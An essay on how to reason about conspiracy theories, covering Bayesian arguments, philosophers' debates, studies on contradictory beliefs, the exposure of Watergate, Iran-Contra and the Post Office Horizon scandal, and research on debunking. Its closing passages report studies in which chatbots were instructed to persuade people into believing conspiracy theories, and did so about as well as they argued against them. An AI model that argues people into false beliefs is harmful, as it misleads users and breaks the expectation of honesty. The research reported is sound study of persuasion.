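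The appeal court said its verdict did not depend on the statistical calculation, but Gill and colleagues argue that the court still relied on an intuition that so many incidents were very unlikely. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after statisticians and others had challenged the case and new medical evidence had appeared.

The hospitals could have avoided much of this bias by defining "suspicious incident" in advance and having doctors classify every death and emergency without seeing the staff schedule, which they don't need to judge whether a patient died naturally.

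Some evidence from medicine suggests that fixing a test in advance affects what researchers find. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed over those years, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat. But a fall from 57 percent to 8 percent suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on choosing what to measure after seeing the results.

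In Britain, the nurse Lucy Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send cases back to an appeal court, is reviewing her convictions. It has directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, according to Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reported that in November her lawyers asked for an urgent review. As of early December 2026, her convictions stand.

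## What happens when contrary evidence arrives, and how real conspiracies were exposed

Four ATF employees told the Oklahoma County grand jury that they had been in the federal building on the morning of the bombing. Someone who believed the agency had warned its staff to stay away could give up the theory or decide that these witnesses were lying. The second option is nearly always available, because we would expect people hiding a plot to lie about it.

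Keeley wrote that conspiracy theories were the only theories he knew of whose supporters count evidence against them as evidence in their favor. When officials present a lot of evidence for their account, some believers take the amount as a sign of how badly the officials want to convince people.

### Why finding nothing should count against a plot

Under Bayes' rule, a theory cannot gain support from every possible result. Before an inquiry, the probability of a plot must equal the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely each result is:

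P(plot) = P(plot | proof) × P(proof) + P(plot | no proof) × P(no proof)

If finding proof of a plot would raise the probability that there was one, finding none must lower it. Suppose someone puts the chance of a plot at 20 percent and thinks an inquiry would have a 40 percent chance of proving a real one. That 20 percent should fall to about 13 percent after one inquiry finds nothing, and to about 2 percent after five independent inquiries find nothing.

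Later inquiries often reuse the same files and witnesses, so the real drop should be smaller. Its size also depends on how thorough the search was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keeley later argued that failing to find a plot is evidence against it if the search was diligent and similar searches have succeeded in similar cases.

Planted evidence is an exception, because a forged document or a false alibi is more likely if someone has something to hide. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) points out that people can fake the appearance of official evidence and mislead experts as well as the public. But a believer needs some reason to think a document is forged besides the fact that it contradicts the theory.

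### Keeley's objection and the replies

Critics often fault conspiracy theories for being unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could ever refute them, but Keeley thought this was the wrong complaint because the people under suspicion may be trying to mislead investigators. Physicists don't face this problem with neutrinos, which are hard to detect but do not try to hide. Richard Nixon and Oliver North, the White House aide who ran much of the Iran-Contra operation, did try to mislead investigators, who might never have uncovered either plot if they had dropped their suspicions at the first contrary evidence.

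Keeley objected instead to how far the distrust has to spread. In the Oklahoma City theory, the only plotters at first were some ATF agents and their immediate superiors. The FBI then investigated and didn't report an ATF plot, so believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy. Journalists hadn't exposed the plot either, so some of them had to be involved too. Keeley argued that the theory should become less believable with each addition. Most of us have never done the experiments or interviewed the witnesses behind what we believe, so a person who distrusts enough institutions has little reason to believe anything. He quoted the writer Robert Anton Wilson's remark about Holocaust denial, that a conspiracy able to deceive us about six million deaths could deceive us about anything.

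The philosopher Steve Clarke replied that believers can usually confine their distrust to particular people and issues. Another philosopher, Juha Räikkä, agreed that most conspiracy theories do not require distrust of institutions in general, but accepted that any that did would be less credible.

An organization can also fail to detect a plot without being part of it. In August 1986, North assured members of the House Intelligence Committee that he was not breaking the ban on military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The committee dropped the matter, and North later admitted that he had misled it. Anyone who still suspected him that autumn had to believe only that he had fooled the committee. Keeley's objection is therefore stronger against theories that require many independent people to lie than against those in which a small group controls the evidence.

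Lee Basham thinks that to judge a conspiracy theory, we need to know how far to trust our institutions, but we cannot know that without knowing how many conspiracies they are hiding. This is a real difficulty, though we can often check one institution's claims against records that another controls, as the 9/11 Commission did with the military's timeline.

### Whether a theory predicts new facts

In 2002 Clarke proposed a test based on the work of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science. Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to protect a theory's central claim by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes led to successful new predictions. He called such a research program progressive. Le Verrier's defense of Newton's theory was progressive because he calculated where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Lakatos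 called a program degenerating if its changes only rescued the theory from one failure after another.

Clarke considered the Watergate theory progressive because journalists used it to make correct predictions about the people involved. His example of a degenerating theory was that Elvis Presley faked his funeral. None of its predictions, such as that his relatives would behave strangely, had been confirmed. He thought the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center was too undeveloped to count as either. Its supporters had one success when NIST accepted Chandler's measurement of free fall, but they have not found the workers or equipment that a demolition would have needed.

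Charles Pigden objected that Clarke had not shown that conspiracy theories in general degenerate, and that historians accept many of them. Clarke has since rejected the idea that conspiracy theories are suspect as a class. According to Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win*, he now argues that people at first dismissed some respectable theories, including the one about Watergate, as "just conspiracy theories."

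His test can still help with a single theory, but it sets no deadline for abandoning it. Someone who applied the test to Watergate at the end of 1972, when prosecutors had charged only seven men, might have given up too soon. In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Nina Poth and Krzysztof Dolega argue that it can be rational to keep a central belief in a conspiracy while revising the assumptions around it.

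M. Giulia Napolitano takes a stricter view in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*. She accepts that a believer should expect some planted evidence but argues that this cannot justify dismissing all counterevidence. She uses the term "conspiracy theory" only for beliefs that people protect from all counterevidence in this way, and concludes that such theories are always irrational. Her definition depends on how a person holds a belief, so two people could believe the same thing about Kennedy's assassination and only one of them would have a conspiracy theory.

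### Believing theories that contradict each other

Rejecting an official account leaves open what happened instead. Someone who blames the CIA for Kennedy's death and someone who blames the Mafia can both dismiss contrary evidence as planted. Some psychologists have concluded that believers do not much mind which theory they accept, even when the theories contradict each other.

The best-known evidence comes from *Dead and alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012). Among 137 British students, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her own death also believed more strongly that someone had murdered her. In a second study, of 102 people, those who believed more strongly that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound in 2011 also believed more strongly that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues found that belief in a cover-up explained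 the link between the two bin Laden theories. They suggested that people accept particular theories because they fit a broader distrust of the authorities.

Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, argued that such results don't show that people believe contradictory theories. Ratings of two theories can be correlated even if nobody believes both. Suppose 100 people rate two theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty accept the official account and give both theories a 1. Ten give the first theory a 4 and the second a 2, and ten do the reverse. The correlation across all 100 is .52, although nobody agrees with both theories.

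van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation in four preregistered studies with 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Participants rated pairs of conflicting theories and said whether they believed the official account. The average correlations were:

| Participants | Correlation between conflicting theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | .40 |
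| People who believed the official account | .43 |
| People who rejected it | −.13 |
| People who rejected it, when the theories disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive | −.25 |

In the British study, people who rejected the official account of Diana's death rated the theory that the government had killed her 3.68 out of 5 on average, but the theory that she had faked her death only 1.31. Most had picked one explanation. The results were less consistent for other topics. Among Dutch participants who rejected the scientific account of climate change, for example, those who thought humans were not causing it were also more likely to say it did not exist (.33).

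The negative correlations are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. People often reject an official account because they favor an alternative, so among those who reject it, people who doubt one alternative will tend to favor the other. But van Prooijen and colleagues were right that the original correlation does not show that many people believe contradictory theories.

Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, argued in August that both sides had used a poor measure. Someone who has lost a key can reasonably give a 50 percent chance to the front door and 50 percent to the kitchen. It would be incoherent to give 90 percent to each, because the chances of explanations that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 100 percent. They converted people's ratings into probabilities A and B, and scored any excess as:

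incoherence = (A + B − 1) / √2

The score is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1 or less, and about 0.71 if a person is certain of both. Miani and colleagues used data on 8,590 people from eight earlier studies and found that people who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories were more often incoherent. For the strongest believers, the probability of being incoherent was 91 percent.

That figure partly depends on how people use rating scales. If the five answers stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, a person who strongly agrees that someone murdered Diana and merely disagrees that she faked her death has a total of 125 percent and counts as incoherent, though few people would say that person believes both theories. Miani and colleagues avoided this problem in a new experiment by asking 469 people for explicit probabilities for competing explanations of fictional events.

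Some of the pairs in the experiment were contradictory, so one explanation had to be true and the other false. Others were contrary, so both could be false, like the two theories about Diana. People were incoherent about contradictory pairs whether or not a conspiracy was involved, which Miani and colleagues attributed to people paying less attention to logic. With contrary pairs, people were incoherent only when a conspiracy was involved, which suggests that they had accepted explanations because they fitted a general worldview.

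The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Van Prooijen and colleagues found that on average fewer than 3 percent of participants endorsed both theories in a pair. An earlier version of the Miani paper, *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, reported that about 40 percent of people high in conspiracy belief had endorsed an incompatible pair at least once. Someone with a 6 percent chance of endorsing both theories in any one pair would have a 39 percent chance of endorsing both in at least one of eight pairs. Strong believers do seem more likely than other people to endorse contradictory theories, but it is rare to believe outright that Diana was murdered and is still alive.

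The idea that a suspicious worldview holds these beliefs together has also become less certain. Arturo Bertero and colleagues analyzed data from nearly 30,000 people in 17 national samples and found that general suspicion of powerful groups was not consistently at the center of the network of beliefs (Dolan, 2026, *New psychology research challenges a popular explanation for why conspiracy theories cluster*). The results varied with the questionnaire and the theories it asked about.

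### Watergate

The exposure of a real conspiracy can also start with a small oddity. Early on June 17, 1972, Frank Wills, a security guard at the Watergate complex in Washington, found tape over a door latch, which kept the door from locking. He removed the tape, thinking workers had left it. When he came back, someone had taped the latch again. Wills called the police, who arrested five men in the offices of the Democratic National Committee.

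The first piece of tape was weak evidence of a crime, because workers often tape doors open. The second was much stronger, since few innocent people would replace the tape in the middle of the night. Wills also found it while checking doors as part of his job, not by searching thousands of photographs of the building for something peculiar.

The burglars had bugging equipment and hundred-dollar bills with consecutive serial numbers. One of them, James McCord, was the security coordinator of Nixon's reelection committee. Two had address books containing the name of Howard Hunt, who had worked for the White House. These links could have been coincidences, so investigators and reporters traced the money. If the campaign had paid for the burglary, its funds should have turned up among the burglars' assets, and a $25,000 check intended for Nixon's campaign had indeed gone into the bank account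 of one of them, Bernard Barker.

Six days after the break-in, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to tell the FBI to stay out of the matter, supposedly for national security reasons. This is the kind of interference Keeley had in mind. But the plotters could not recruit every institution that got in their way. The CIA's leaders soon stopped cooperating, and the FBI's investigation continued.

In March 1973, McCord wrote to the judge that the defendants had been under political pressure to plead guilty and keep quiet, and that witnesses had lied. In June, John Dean, Nixon's former White House lawyer, testified that the president had taken part in the cover-up. Dean also said he suspected that Nixon had recorded one of their conversations. When Senate staff asked another former aide, Alexander Butterfield, about this, he revealed that Nixon had a taping system.

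The psychologist Ulric Neisser later checked Dean's testimony against the tapes of two conversations. He found that Dean had gotten many details wrong, including who had said what, but was right that there was a cover-up. Nixon resigned in August 1974, days after the Supreme Court forced him to surrender the recordings. Even a proven conspiracy can leave errant data, such as the eighteen-and-a-half-minute gap in one tape that nobody has fully explained.

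### Iran-Contra

On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons for the Contras. The only survivor, an American named Eugene Hasenfus, said he believed he was working for the CIA. The Reagan administration denied any connection with the flight, but telephone records from a house the crew had used in El Salvador showed calls to Oliver North's office.

A month later, a Lebanese magazine reported that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Nothing about the crash pointed to Iran, and the story did not explain who was paying for the Contras' weapons, so anyone who connected the two that week would have been guessing.

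Justice Department lawyers discovered the connection on November 22, when they searched North's files and found a memo proposing to spend $12 million from the Iranian sales on supplies for the Contras. North had been shredding papers but had missed this one. He and his superior, John Poindexter, had also deleted electronic messages without realizing that backup copies existed. An independent prosecutor eventually charged fourteen people and obtained eleven convictions, although appeals courts overturned two of them and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of those charged.

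### The Post Office scandal

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the computer company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, started to find that Horizon showed more money than they had in the till. The Post Office made many of them repay these shortfalls and prosecuted others for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

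Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. The shortfall doubled as she followed the instructions. A Post Office investigator found no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with it anyway. She pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid the theft charge.

The shortfalls were real evidence that something was wrong, though a single shortfall could not show the cause. The subpostmaster might have stolen the money or made a mistake, or the software might have been at fault. The shortfalls also differed from most of the anomalies in the Kennedy record because everyone had agreed beforehand that the accounts should balance, so nobody had to decide afterward what counted as strange.

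Many subpostmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else was having such trouble. In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, organized a campaign. Honest people in unconnected branches were describing the same problem with the same software. If they were right, Fujitsu's technical records should contain evidence of software errors that could create false shortfalls.

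The records did contain such errors. Notes of a 2010 meeting show that Post Office and Fujitsu staff knew of a bug affecting about 60 branches and worried that disclosing it could affect court cases. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence at trials had failed to mention known bugs. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020. It also said for years that Fujitsu could not alter branch accounts remotely, but a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified that he and his colleagues had done so.

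Bates and 554 others took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

This case is less clearly a conspiracy than the other two. The subpostmasters at first claimed only that the software was faulty. Some people certainly withheld evidence, but many employees may have believed that Horizon worked. An organization can do great harm when some members hide a problem and the rest do not ask about it.

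### The conspiracies nobody has found

In all three cases, documents and insiders confirmed what the odd detail had suggested. But we know only about the conspiracies that someone exposed, so we can't conclude that every conspiracy leaves such evidence. Suppose that half of all plots leave written records, and that investigators expose 40 percent of these but only 5 percent of the others. Then 89 percent of exposed plots would have left records, compared with half of all plots.

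Luck also played a large part. Wills could have missed the tape, and North could have shredded the memo. In 1971 burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers. The files helped expose a secret program the bureau had run for about fifteen years to disrupt political groups.

The same problem affects estimates of how long people can keep a secret. In 2016 the physicist David Grimes calculated that conspiracies involving a thousand or more people would probably fail. He based his estimate of how often people leak on three real conspiracies, all of which had come to light, so he may have overestimated how likely leaks are. Dentith also objects that when an institution takes part in a plot, usually only a few of its members know about it.

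Undetected conspiracies are a reason to set the prior probability of a plot somewhat higher than we would from the known cases alone, but they don't make any particular anomaly stronger evidence. For example, a hidden plot somewhere in the government would not make it more likely that Witt's umbrella was a signal.

### How far correction works

Researchers have also tried to change people's minds about conspiracy theories. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a review by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz that combined 56 samples totaling 27,996 participants. The average effect was a difference between groups of 0.16 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the range of belief to about the 44th percentile.

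Checking a theory's specific claims, such as its dates and numbers, worked better than ridicule or general advice to be skeptical. Giving people another explanation for the event, as Witt's testimony did for the umbrella, also seemed to help. Some attempts barely changed beliefs, and others appeared to strengthen them. Most studies measured beliefs only immediately afterward, and many were small or at high risk of bias, partly because participants could guess what the researchers wanted.

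Conversations with AI chatbots have produced some of the largest effects. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in the journal Science on an experiment with 2,190 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. One group then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers told to argue against the theory using evidence. A comparison group talked with the model about something unrelated.

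Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 64, still leaning toward the theory. Roughly a quarter of participants, however, ended below the midpoint. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

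These results suggest that believers do not ignore all contrary evidence. A chatbot can address the particular details that convinced a person, which a general article may never mention. *Just the Facts*, a follow-up by the same researchers the next year, found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts and evidence. According to PsyPost, a later study found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines.

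Chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In January 2026, Costello and colleagues released *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Participants talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the researchers told the model to argue either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants also rated the chatbot more favorably when it argued for the theory.

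Because the participants started out unsure, the experiments do not show how easily a chatbot could create a firm and lasting belief. Companies have since replaced GPT-4o with more capable models, which may behave differently. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, though someone who wanted to spread one could leave out that instruction.
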